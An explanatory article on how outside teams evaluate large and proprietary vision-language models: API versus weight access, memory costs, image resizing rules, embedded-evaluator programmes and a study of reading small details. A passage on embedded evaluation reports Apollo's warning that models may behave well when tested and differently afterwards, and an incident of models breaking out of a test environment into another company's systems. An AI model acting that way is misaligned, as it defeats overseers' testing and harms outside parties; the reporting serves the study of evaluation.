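# Evaluating very large and proprietary multimodal models with limited access and budget

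## What is being measured, and why access and cost get in the way

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, audio or video as input as well as text. For example, a user can upload a photograph of a receipt, ask for the total and get a written answer. Researchers often call the kind that takes images and text a vision-language model. Developers publish test scores for multimodal models, but independent testers have found that some models perform worse than their developers reported, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. Outsiders therefore have reason to run their own tests, but they can often use a model only through a service that its owner runs, and every question they send to that service costs money.

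### Models, tokens and benchmarks

A model consists mainly of parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the owner's service or by agreement. They usually use an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send inputs to a hosted model and receive replies. An endpoint is one named model at one API address, with the default settings that apply there.

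Models read and write in tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) explains that for images, most services treat a small square patch of pixels as a token; recent Claude models, made by Anthropic, use patches of 28 by 28 pixels. A 12-megapixel photograph becomes 1,064 tokens at the default setting of Google's Gemini, about as many as 800 words of English. Services charge by the token, so a question about an image costs much more than its few words suggest.

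A model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The logarithm of a token's probability is called its log-probability. Many services return only the text, without these numbers.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each consisting of a question, an image or other input, and the correct answer. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) sorts 33 image benchmarks into nine groups by the ability they test, including reading charts, reading documents, counting objects, judging where things are in space, and solving mathematical problems that come with a diagram. The headline score is normally the average over all items. Item-level results, which record each model's answer and score on every item, contain more information than that average, since two models can both score 80% and fail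 on different questions.

### Capability and robustness

Evaluators usually measure capability by clean accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly when the inputs are unaltered. Robustness is how much of that accuracy the model keeps when the inputs change. Photographs outside a benchmark are often dark, blurred, compressed or tilted. Evaluators imitate these conditions with corruptions, which are controlled changes such as blur, noise or rotation, each applied at a stated severity.

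Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measured both for eleven open-weight models. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, has 8 billion parameters. On a sample of 869 items from MMBench, a general multiple-choice benchmark, it answered 90.2% correctly, which is a result about capability. They then put the same questions with altered images and computed, for each corruption:

drop = clean accuracy − accuracy under the corruption

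A robustness figure means little without the name of the corruption and its severity. Mild glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels like frosted glass, lowered the model's score by about 8 points. Heavy upsampling, a distortion that comes from resizing, lowered it by 30.2 points to 60.0%, about two thirds of its clean score. Yet the strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by only 0.3 points on average.

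Capability is a poor guide to robustness. In the same tests, Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both had a clean accuracy of 88.4%, but under the worst corruption Qwen3-VL-4B lost 26.3 points and Molmo2-8B, with twice as many parameters, lost 33.9. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that results from MMRobust-Bench, a separate benchmark covering 14 corruptions on seven test sets, show only a weak correlation between capability and robustness.

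A small drop in score on corrupted images can also mislead, because the model may have relied little on the images in the first place. On MMMU-Pro, a harder exam-style benchmark, Molmo2-8B never lost more than 5.6 points, while the stronger Qwen3-VL-30B lost up to 14.5. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images entirely, Molmo2-8B's score fell by only 7.4 points, compared with 17.0 for Qwen3-VL-30B. Some benchmarks make this problem worse. The DatologyAI Team found that models could answer over 70% of the items in VQA-v2, an older and widely used benchmark, without seeing the image. Such items raise every model's score and hide the effect of any corruption.

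### What the weights allow

An evaluator who has the weights can read the model's probabilities, which matters most for robustness. If blur lowers the probability of the right answer from 95% to 55%, the model still gives the same answer and its accuracy does not change. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 13 models under 19 types of corruption. They found that a model may keep its answer while the support for it weakens, and that mild corruption can even raise accuracy while the probabilities across the options get worse.

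Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, show what a study loses without such numbers. They tested how models handle an image that contradicts expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of the expected parrot. For eleven open models, they measured how strongly each preferred the answer in the image to the expected one, and they could track that preference shrinking as they blurred the eagle, whether or not the answer changed. On three closed models, they could run only the part of the experiment that needs just the models' answers, and they had to use the open models' values for the strength of each expectation.

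Evaluators also need the weights to compute gradients, because the calculation runs backwards through the whole network. A gradient shows how much the score of an answer would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. An evaluator can use it to find the small change to an image that does the most damage, which ordinary blur or noise would rarely produce. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the techniques that queries alone do not permit. Someone with only an API has to search by trial and error, or build the attack on another model and hope that it works on the target too. Casper and colleagues judge both methods less reliable and less efficient for finding unusual failures.

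Evaluators who use an API may not know exactly which model they have tested. The owner of a service can change the model behind a name, whereas a downloaded model stays the same and can be tested again a year later. In 2025, Meta faced criticism that it had used specialized variants of its Llama 4 model to improve leaderboard rankings, though Stanford HAI notes that the company disputed this. An API user can record the version that a service reports, as Vohra and Xu did, but has to trust that the report is accurate.

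Limited control over the images is easier to overlook. Before an image reaches the model, software resizes it or cuts it into pieces. An evaluator running an open-weight model can inspect that software and change its settings, but a service applies its own rules. In an example from Vohra and Xu, a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8000 by 6000 pixels is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude, and OpenAI's default setting rejects the photograph. If Claude then gets the car's colour wrong, a user who does not know the resizing rule cannot tell whether the model or the resizing caused the error. Resizing can also spoil a robustness test. Vankadaru and DuTell found that blur or noise on a full-size image mostly disappears when certain models' own software shrinks it, so a model can look robust to a corruption that was mostly removed before the image reached it.

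Testing through an API has the advantage of testing what people use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum an auditor needs, because it yields concrete evidence about a specific system and the results reflect how that system behaves in practice. This is right, though the evidence describes the system only as it was on the day of the test.

### Undisclosed size and costly hardware

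Often nobody outside the company knows how large a closed model is. Stanford HAI counts the most capable models among the least transparent. Without a parameter count, an evaluator cannot tell how much of a model's lead comes from scale, or whether two closed models are a fair match. Vohra and Xu instead matched models by product tier, comparing three companies' small models with one another and then their mid-sized ones. This compares models that the companies sell as equivalent, which may be what a buyer wants to know, but it does not establish whether they are similar in size.

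An evaluation without closed models would omit most of the strongest models. In March 2026, closed models held six of the top ten places on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers. The best closed model scored 1,503 points and the best open-weight model 1,454.

The largest open-weight models have public sizes, but the hardware needed to run them is hard to obtain. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) called the world's largest open-weights model. The Kimi blog says it has 2.8 trillion parameters and native vision, meaning that it takes images without a separate add-on. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, the weights fill about 5.56 terabytes, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an account of the model's training by the Chinese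 financial news site 华尔街见闻. Holding them takes more than 70 graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Only about 104 billion parameters are used for a given token, which saves computation, but the rest must still be available. At the same precision, a model of 8 billion parameters fills 16 gigabytes and fits on one such GPU.

Some large models need less hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a multimodal model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Bell (2026), in *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs*, put the requirement at a terabyte. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up about 1.6 terabytes, so the version that fits on the two machines must store them at lower precision. An evaluator would want to know whether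 the lower precision changes the model's answers.

Many outside groups will instead pay a company that hosts such models. Meta names seven hosts for Muse Spark Open. Using a host solves the hardware problem, but the group loses some of the control that open weights were supposed to provide, because the host decides which copy of the model runs and what happens to an image before it reaches the model.

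The number of runs multiplies all of these costs. Saxena and colleagues tested each model on 133 altered settings, the clean images, and the questions without images, for a total of 135 runs per benchmark. For the 869 MMBench items, that comes to 117,315 answers from a single model. Those items were only a 20% sample, drawn to keep the work manageable, and the largest model tested had 30 billion parameters. Evaluators need processor time to generate this many answers on their own machines, and if they use a paid API, they are charged for every call.

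Long answers raise the cost of evaluation. Many models have a reasoning setting that controls how much they work through a problem before answering, and this working counts as tokens. The DatologyAI Team note that a detailed image and a long chain of reasoning can together exceed tens of thousands of tokens for one item. Evaluation is costly for developers too. The team cite one account in which it took nearly 20% of the computing budget for the later stage of training the language model OLMo3.

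### A team with $3,000 and 1,000 questions

For example, an outside team might have $3,000 and 1,000 image questions with known correct answers, and want to compare three models. Model A is a large closed model whose owner does not disclose its size. Model B is a cheaper closed model. The team can reach both only through an API. Model C is an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which the team can download.

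The team wants to know which of the three models gets the most questions right when the images are unaltered, and how much of that accuracy each model keeps when the images are blurred, noisy or rotated. The $3,000 has to cover both measurements for all three models. Running A on the full set of clean questions leaves less money for the corrupted versions and for a second run to check whether the answers are stable. The team can read C's probabilities, fix its version and decide how to prepare its images, but A and B may return only text.

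## Choosing and securing a level of access

An evaluator should decide what to measure before asking for access, because deeper access usually costs more or gives the model's owner more say over publication. The team with $3,000 and 1,000 image questions only needs to send questions and save replies to find out how often model A answers correctly. To learn what goes wrong inside A when a chart is upside down, the team would need access that A's owner gives to almost nobody.

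### Chat products and APIs

The easiest place to start is the consumer chat product, the website or app that the public uses. Uploading twenty photographs takes a few minutes and gives a fair idea of what ordinary users see. The chat product is poorly suited to benchmarking, however, because the company adds its own instructions to each conversation, may switch models in the background, and may let the model search the web or crop the image with a tool. An evaluator often cannot see these changes or turn them off. Terms of use also commonly forbid automated use, so someone would have to paste in 1,000 questions by hand.

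Through a public API, the evaluator can specify the model, ask each question in a new conversation with the same wording, and save every reply. This is enough to measure accuracy on clean inputs, accuracy on inputs the evaluator corrupts before uploading, variation between repeated runs, and the effect of the reasoning setting. The API does not give access to gradients or the model's internal activity.

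Some APIs also return log-probabilities, usually for only a few of the most likely tokens at each step. With these, a team can detect when a model's support for an answer weakens even though the answer stays the same, as Sui and colleagues found. The short list limits what the team can measure. If a service returns the five most likely tokens, the fifth has a probability of 2%, and the letter of the right answer is not among them, the team knows only that the letter's probability is at most 2%. Log-probabilities are even less useful when a model writes out its reasoning first, because it will often then give its final letter a probability near 100%, even if a second run would end at a different letter.

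Before sending anything, the team should save a dated copy of the terms of use and check whether they restrict automated testing or the publication of results, how long the company keeps inputs, and whether it may train on them. A private test set loses much of its value once its questions enter a model's training data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat the evaluators' wish to protect their tests and the developers' wish to protect their models as a joint problem. Consumer products often let the company train on conversations unless the user opts out. API terms usually protect inputs better, but a company that promises not to train on them may still store them for some weeks to look for abuse. Some companies will waive storage for customers who apply.

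The team can also limit what it reveals. It can debug its code on 100 questions that it is willing to expose, and send the other 900 only when everything works. The correct answers can stay on its own computer unless it pays for a hosted judge model to grade free-form replies, in which case it has to send the answer key along with the questions.

### Research credits and early access

Some companies offer research credits, which pay for API calls but rarely allow measurements that ordinary API access doesn't. A team normally has to apply for them, so the company learns of the study in advance, and they cover only that company's models. If a team has credits for model A but not for model B, it will be tempted to run A more often, which would make its results for A more precise than those for B. The team should plan the same runs for both models, disclose the credits, and get written confirmation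 that the company has no say over publication.

A few outsiders can test a model before its release, sometimes with more access than the public API provides. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models. The access included the raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

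Early access is often short. Some outside reviewers have had less than a week before release and others more than 20 business days. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that even specialists such as METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. Developers have a reason to hurry outside reviewers, since each day of testing a near-final model can delay its release. An academic team with early access would also have to repeat part of its test after launch, because the developer may change the model in the meantime.

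Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes an arrangement that requires less of the developer. The evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and returns the replies. Apollo wants to use this to detect models that hide their aims, but an academic team could propose the same arrangement for an image benchmark. The team would have to hand over all its questions and trust the developer to run them as written. It also could not follow up on a surprising reply, which is why Apollo considers direct access to the checkpoints more useful.

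### Open weights, rented or owned

A team can use an open-weight model through a hosting company's API. This allows much the same measurements as a closed model's API, sometimes with log-probabilities as well, and the parameter count is public. However, some hosts serve altered versions of the weights, and the team must check how long the host keeps the questions it receives.

The team can rent GPUs by the hour, install the model on them and make every measurement that needs the weights, including probabilities, gradients and the model's internal activity. It can make the same measurements on its own machines and keep the test questions on site, but it has to buy and maintain the hardware. In both cases, the team should check the model's licence for limits on use.

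Whether a model fits on a machine is mostly a matter of multiplication:

memory for the weights (GB) = parameters (billions) × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. A common server holds eight GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total, so the model needs two such servers. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up 500 GB and fit on one server. The table shows how many servers models of other sizes need for their weights alone.

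| Model | Two bytes | One byte | Four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, 8 billion parameters | 16 GB, one GPU | 8 GB, one GPU | 4 GB, one GPU |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion | 1,632 GB, 3 servers | 816 GB, 2 servers | 408 GB, 1 server |
| A trillion-parameter model | 2,000 GB, 4 servers | 1,000 GB, 2 servers | 500 GB, 1 server |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB, 9 servers | 2,800 GB, 5 servers | 1,400 GB, 3 servers |

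The real requirement is higher because four-bit formats also store a scale for each small group of weights. One common format adds eight bits for every 32 weights, which brings the trillion-parameter model to about 531 GB and leaves 109 GB free. The model needs some of that space to store numbers for each token at every layer, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. A model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token at each layer needs about 0.25 MB per token. A question with a detailed image and long reasoning might run to 20,000 tokens and take up 4.9 GB, so the server could handle at most 22 such questions at once. Computing gradients takes even more memory, because the backward calculation uses intermediate results from every layer.

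Compressing a model to four bits rounds every weight to one of 16 values. This can change the model's answers, and it may affect clean and corrupted images differently. For example, a model might score 85% on clean images and 75% on blurred ones, while its compressed version scores 84% and 70%. The drop is 10 points for the original and 14 for the compressed version, so it would be wrong to report the second figure for the original. The team should therefore treat the compressed version as a different model and report its results under a separate name. To draw any conclusions about the original, the team has to run both on at least a sample of the same questions. Some developers release their models in four bits from the start, in which case the four-bit version is the original.

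### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that black-box access, which shows an evaluator only inputs and outputs, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Queries show that a model fails on certain inputs but give little insight into why, and an auditor who does not know why cannot predict where else it will fail. With white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal activity, an auditor can run gradient searches, study which parts of the network produce a failure, and retrain the model slightly to see whether a dangerous ability is merely hidden. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They argue that this need not leak trade secrets, because auditors can work on secure premises, through restricted interfaces and under legal obligations. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how evaluators could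 get deeper access remotely without endangering the developer's data.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and argues that even full access to a finished model comes too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that a model capable of deception could behave well when it knows it is being tested and differently afterwards. Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Apollo argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier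 in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, as it was working to become an embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the company.

Some evidence suggests that deeper access changes conclusions. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of an internal Anthropic document for METR. The non-public version contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). After seeing these examples, the reviewers judged two risks to be higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public information suggested.

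Access does not guarantee a good evaluation. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and asks how to ensure that outsiders' results are useful now that companies have promised to let them in. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor's verdict therefore rests on judgment that outsiders cannot check, and Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that reviewers need the right expertise and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

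These arguments mostly concern audits for dangerous behaviour and apply less strongly to the team's image questions. To count how many of 1,000 charts a model reads correctly, the team can use its replies as evidence, and anyone with an account can repeat the test while the model remains available. An API is enough to measure accuracy on a defined set of inputs, compare two products on that set, and measure how much accuracy drops under a specified corruption. A single reply can also prove that a particular failure exists.

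API access is not enough to prove that a failure never occurs. If a model shows no failures of some kind on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, its true failure rate on similar photographs is probably below 0.3% (three divided by 1,000, at 95% confidence). This bound does not apply to photographs that an attacker has altered. A team also normally cannot establish through an API why the model fails, whether its training data contained the test questions, or how much of its score comes from its size.

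### Access like an employee's

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

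According to 春夏冬, METR's six-member team received company hardware, workspace and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data and legally privileged documents, and it shares details of model architecture only with explicit internal approval. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. METR may still say publicly what access it had. Other evaluators get less access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, the company decides what access a narrow study needs and must approve publication.

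OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice.
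- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It can sample checkpoints and read monitoring records from that run.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, who quotes OpenAI's descriptions, thinks that this looks much like contract work.
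- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

Apollo and Transluce have different publication terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets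 out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's general principles for assessors also include time to fix findings before publication.

Critics compare this with what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) lists desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish among the promises. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes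 the programme but considers Altman's pledge unmet. The critics are right on this point, because Transluce itself describes its access as not comparable to an employee's.

Anthropic's arrangement gives more access, but readers may still not see the evidence. In its October review, METR had worked only from an internal report, and Anthropic removed nothing, though it could have vetoed publication. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Deeper access brings evaluators closer to trade secrets, so readers of such reports will often have to trust a conclusion whose basis they cannot inspect.

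On 18 September more than 100 researchers and organization leaders had set out what they would require. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies bring in several organizations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
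3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering results, and funding does not depend on pleasing them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid conversations with staff.

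OpenAI's pilots do not meet the fifth condition. Transluce's terms also allow redaction of "other non-public information", which is broader than the third condition permits. Anthropic comes closer to meeting the conditions in its work with METR, but its work with the consulting firm Accenture is hard to reconcile with the first, which excludes evaluators that have other significant business with the company. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation work, and Constantin reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist.

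These programmes offer an ordinary academic team very little direct help. They admit small groups of approved specialists to study deception, safeguards and internal use. None of the agreements with METR or OpenAI's four assessors covers how well a model reads a chart or interprets a blurred photograph. The programmes also do not provide weights that the team could take away and use to repeat a measurement. The published reports may still be useful background on how a developer trains and monitors its models. The Forum regards embedding as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

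An academic team can still borrow the disclosure rules by stating in its paper who paid for the API calls, which version of the terms applied, whether anyone at the company read the draft, and what access it requested but did not get. The team with $3,000 can compare the models by using the public APIs for A and B and running C in full two-byte precision on a single rented GPU.

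## Checking what the service does to images before the model sees them

Even if the team uploads the same photograph to models A and B, the models may receive different images, because each service processes uploads by its own rules. These rules can also differ between versions of one company's models.

### Shrinking, tiling and rejection

Services limit how many tokens an image may take up. Where each token covers a square patch of fixed size, this also limits the number of pixels. Some services shrink an oversized image until it fits, and some return an error instead of an answer. Other software cuts the image into tiles, which the model processes along with a small overview of the whole image.

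Anthropic's *Vision* limits images for Claude 4.7 and later models to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens, where each token covers a patch of 28 by 28 pixels. The limits for earlier models are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. The software finds the largest size that meets both limits and keeps the image's proportions. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the token limit determines the final size of nearly all photos, and the long-side limit matters only for elongated images such as panoramas.

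Gemini has a resolution setting instead. Google's *Media resolution* lists caps of 280, 560, 1,120 and 2,240 tokens per image, with 1,120 as the default. Google does not state how many pixels each token covers. Vohra and Xu found that the tokens form a grid with the shape of the image, so a 4:3 photo of any size becomes 38 by 28 tokens at the default setting.

OpenAI divides images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. By default, GPT-6 Astra receives an image at full size, and the API rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches. The "high" setting shrinks the image to at most 2,500 patches. OpenAI's guide does not cover GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol, but Vohra and Xu tested both and measured the same behaviour. They also tested an open-weight Qwen model through a host that shrinks images only above 16,384 tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.

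These rules give very different results for the drone photograph, which is 8000 by 6000 pixels and contains a car 20 pixels wide. Claude's software reduces it to 2212 by 1659 pixels, which is 79 columns and 60 rows of patches, or 4,740 tokens. One more pixel of width would add an 80th column and bring the total to 80 × 60 = 4,800, which is over the limit. On OpenAI's default setting, the photograph needs 250 × 188 = 47,000 patches, so the API rejects it. The last column of the table gives the car's width under each rule.

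| Service and setting | Image the model receives | Image tokens | Width of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, newer models | 2212 × 1659 | 4,740 | 5.5 pixels |
| Claude, older limits | 1270 × 952 | 1,564 | 3.2 pixels |
| Gemini, default | about 2,550 pixels wide (estimate) | 1,064 | about 6.4 pixels |
| OpenAI, default | none, because the API rejects it | none | none |
| OpenAI, "high" | 1824 × 1368 | 2,942 | 4.6 pixels |
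| Qwen, hosted | 4704 × 3520 | 16,170 | 11.8 pixels |

The Qwen row depends on the host, because two hosts of the same open-weight model can shrink the same image by different amounts. Sample code from Alibaba Cloud, the cloud arm of the company that develops Qwen, sets a limit of 8,192 tokens, half the limit that Vohra and Xu found. Under that limit, the photo would shrink to 3328 by 2496 pixels and the car to 8.3 pixels.

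The rules also change between versions of a model. On OpenAI's default setting, GPT-6 Astra receives a 12-megapixel photo at its full 4000 by 3000 pixels, while GPT-5.4 receives 1824 by 1368. The older GPT-4o receives 1024 by 768, split into tiles of up to 512 by 512. If a team repeats last year's test on a newer model with the setting unchanged, part of any improvement may come from the larger image.

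Tiling can change a model's scores on individual benchmarks while barely changing its average. Deshmukh, Chumachenko and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL*, describe an open-weight model whose software cuts an image into as many as 12 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and adds an overview. They also trained a version that takes the image whole. The two versions averaged 75.0 and 74.8 over ten benchmarks. On OCRBench-V2, which tests reading text in images, the tiled version scored 3.8 points higher in English and 4.8 points lower in Chinese. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since they trained each version separately.

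### How small a text can the models read?

Vohra and Xu measured how small a detail can be before a service's image preparation erases it. They tested seven models at a low reasoning setting: the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B and two models each from OpenAI (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol), Google (Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5).

Their reading test works like an optician's letter chart. Each image shows a random five-character code of letters and digits on a small white label, on a plain grey background called the canvas. A thick red ring around the label makes it easy to find. There are ten text sizes, with capitals 4 to 128 pixels tall, and four canvas sizes. A full test uses 20 codes for each combination of text and canvas size, or 800 images. Each character is one of 22, so a model has about a one in five million chance of guessing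 a whole code. The readable size is the height of capitals at which a model reads half of the codes without any errors.

| Model and setting | 1024 × 768 | 2048 × 1536 | 4096 × 3072 | 8000 × 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, default | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, default | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, "high" (same as default) | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
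| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "high" (same as default) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, default | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6 Luna, "high" | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

All seven models could read text 6 pixels tall or less on the smallest canvas, but the text had to be two to four times as tall on the largest. For a common 8K photo of 7680 by 4320 pixels, Vohra and Xu predict that the smallest readable text is 10 to 13 pixels tall at default settings, except OpenAI's, which reject such a photo.

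If shrinking were the whole explanation, text covering the same number of tokens should be equally readable on every canvas. Vohra and Xu made this their first hypothesis and required the readable sizes, counted in tokens, to agree within 25%. Only Haiku (under both the newer and older limits) and Luna at "high" met this requirement. Sonnet and Sol at "high" came close.

Gemini failed because each of its tokens carries more detail on a large image than on a small one. Gemini Flash behaves as if the service shrinks each image to a fixed width, about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at the default setting, and then spreads the tokens over the resized image. Token counts therefore understate how much image detail Gemini receives.

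Qwen's failure has a different cause. Its host doesn't alter the three smaller canvases, yet the smallest text Qwen could read rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across them, so a model can miss a detail even when the service delivers it intact. On the largest canvas, Qwen received more than twice as many pixels per side as Sonnet but still needed larger text.

Vohra and Xu also expected the models to confidently report a code when the text was far too small to read, but the models rarely did. When Sonnet and Sol stated high confidence, as they did in 98% of these cases, it was in the answer that the code was unreadable.

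### Results on real photos

The second part of the study used 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos. Of these, 191 came from V*Bench, which covers everyday scenes, and 150 from HR-Bench 8K. The other 260 came from MME-RealWorld, half of them on aerial and satellite images and half on monitoring images. Vohra and Xu gave every question an extra option for when the image does not show enough detail to tell. They marked the question wrong if the model chose this option or if the photo was rejected.

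Six of the models received each photo in several ways. The "as is" version was the original file at default settings. The tiled version was an overview plus a grid of four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. In the two-step zoom, the model first named the region it needed, then received that region at full detail with an overview. Qwen received the photos only "as is".

| Model | As is | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
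|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.5% | not tested | not tested |

Tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points. Sol's accuracy rose by 33 points, which moved it from sixth of the seven models to first, only 0.2 points ahead of Sonnet.

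Sol's low first score came mostly from rejections. OpenAI's default rejected the photos for 215 of the 601 questions, including 144 of the 150 from HR-Bench. Sol correctly answered about 305 of the 386 questions whose photos were accepted, which is 79.0% of those questions but only 50.7% of the full set. Someone who saw only the 50.7% might conclude that Sol is bad at reading images. The 79.0% is not directly comparable with the other models' scores either, because the accepted photos are the smaller ones and may be easier.

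Only part of the gain from tiles comes from undoing the service's shrinking. On the 304 questions whose photos reached Claude at full size, tiles still raised Haiku's score by 12.2 points and Sonnet's by 5.3. Vohra and Xu think this is because a small object is easier to recognise when it fills more of the image. Tiling therefore makes the test easier as well as restoring lost detail.

The models' answers do not always show that a detail is missing. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles and wrong without them. Without tiles, the Claude and Gemini models answered that they could not tell in about half of these cases. The Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of them, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models.

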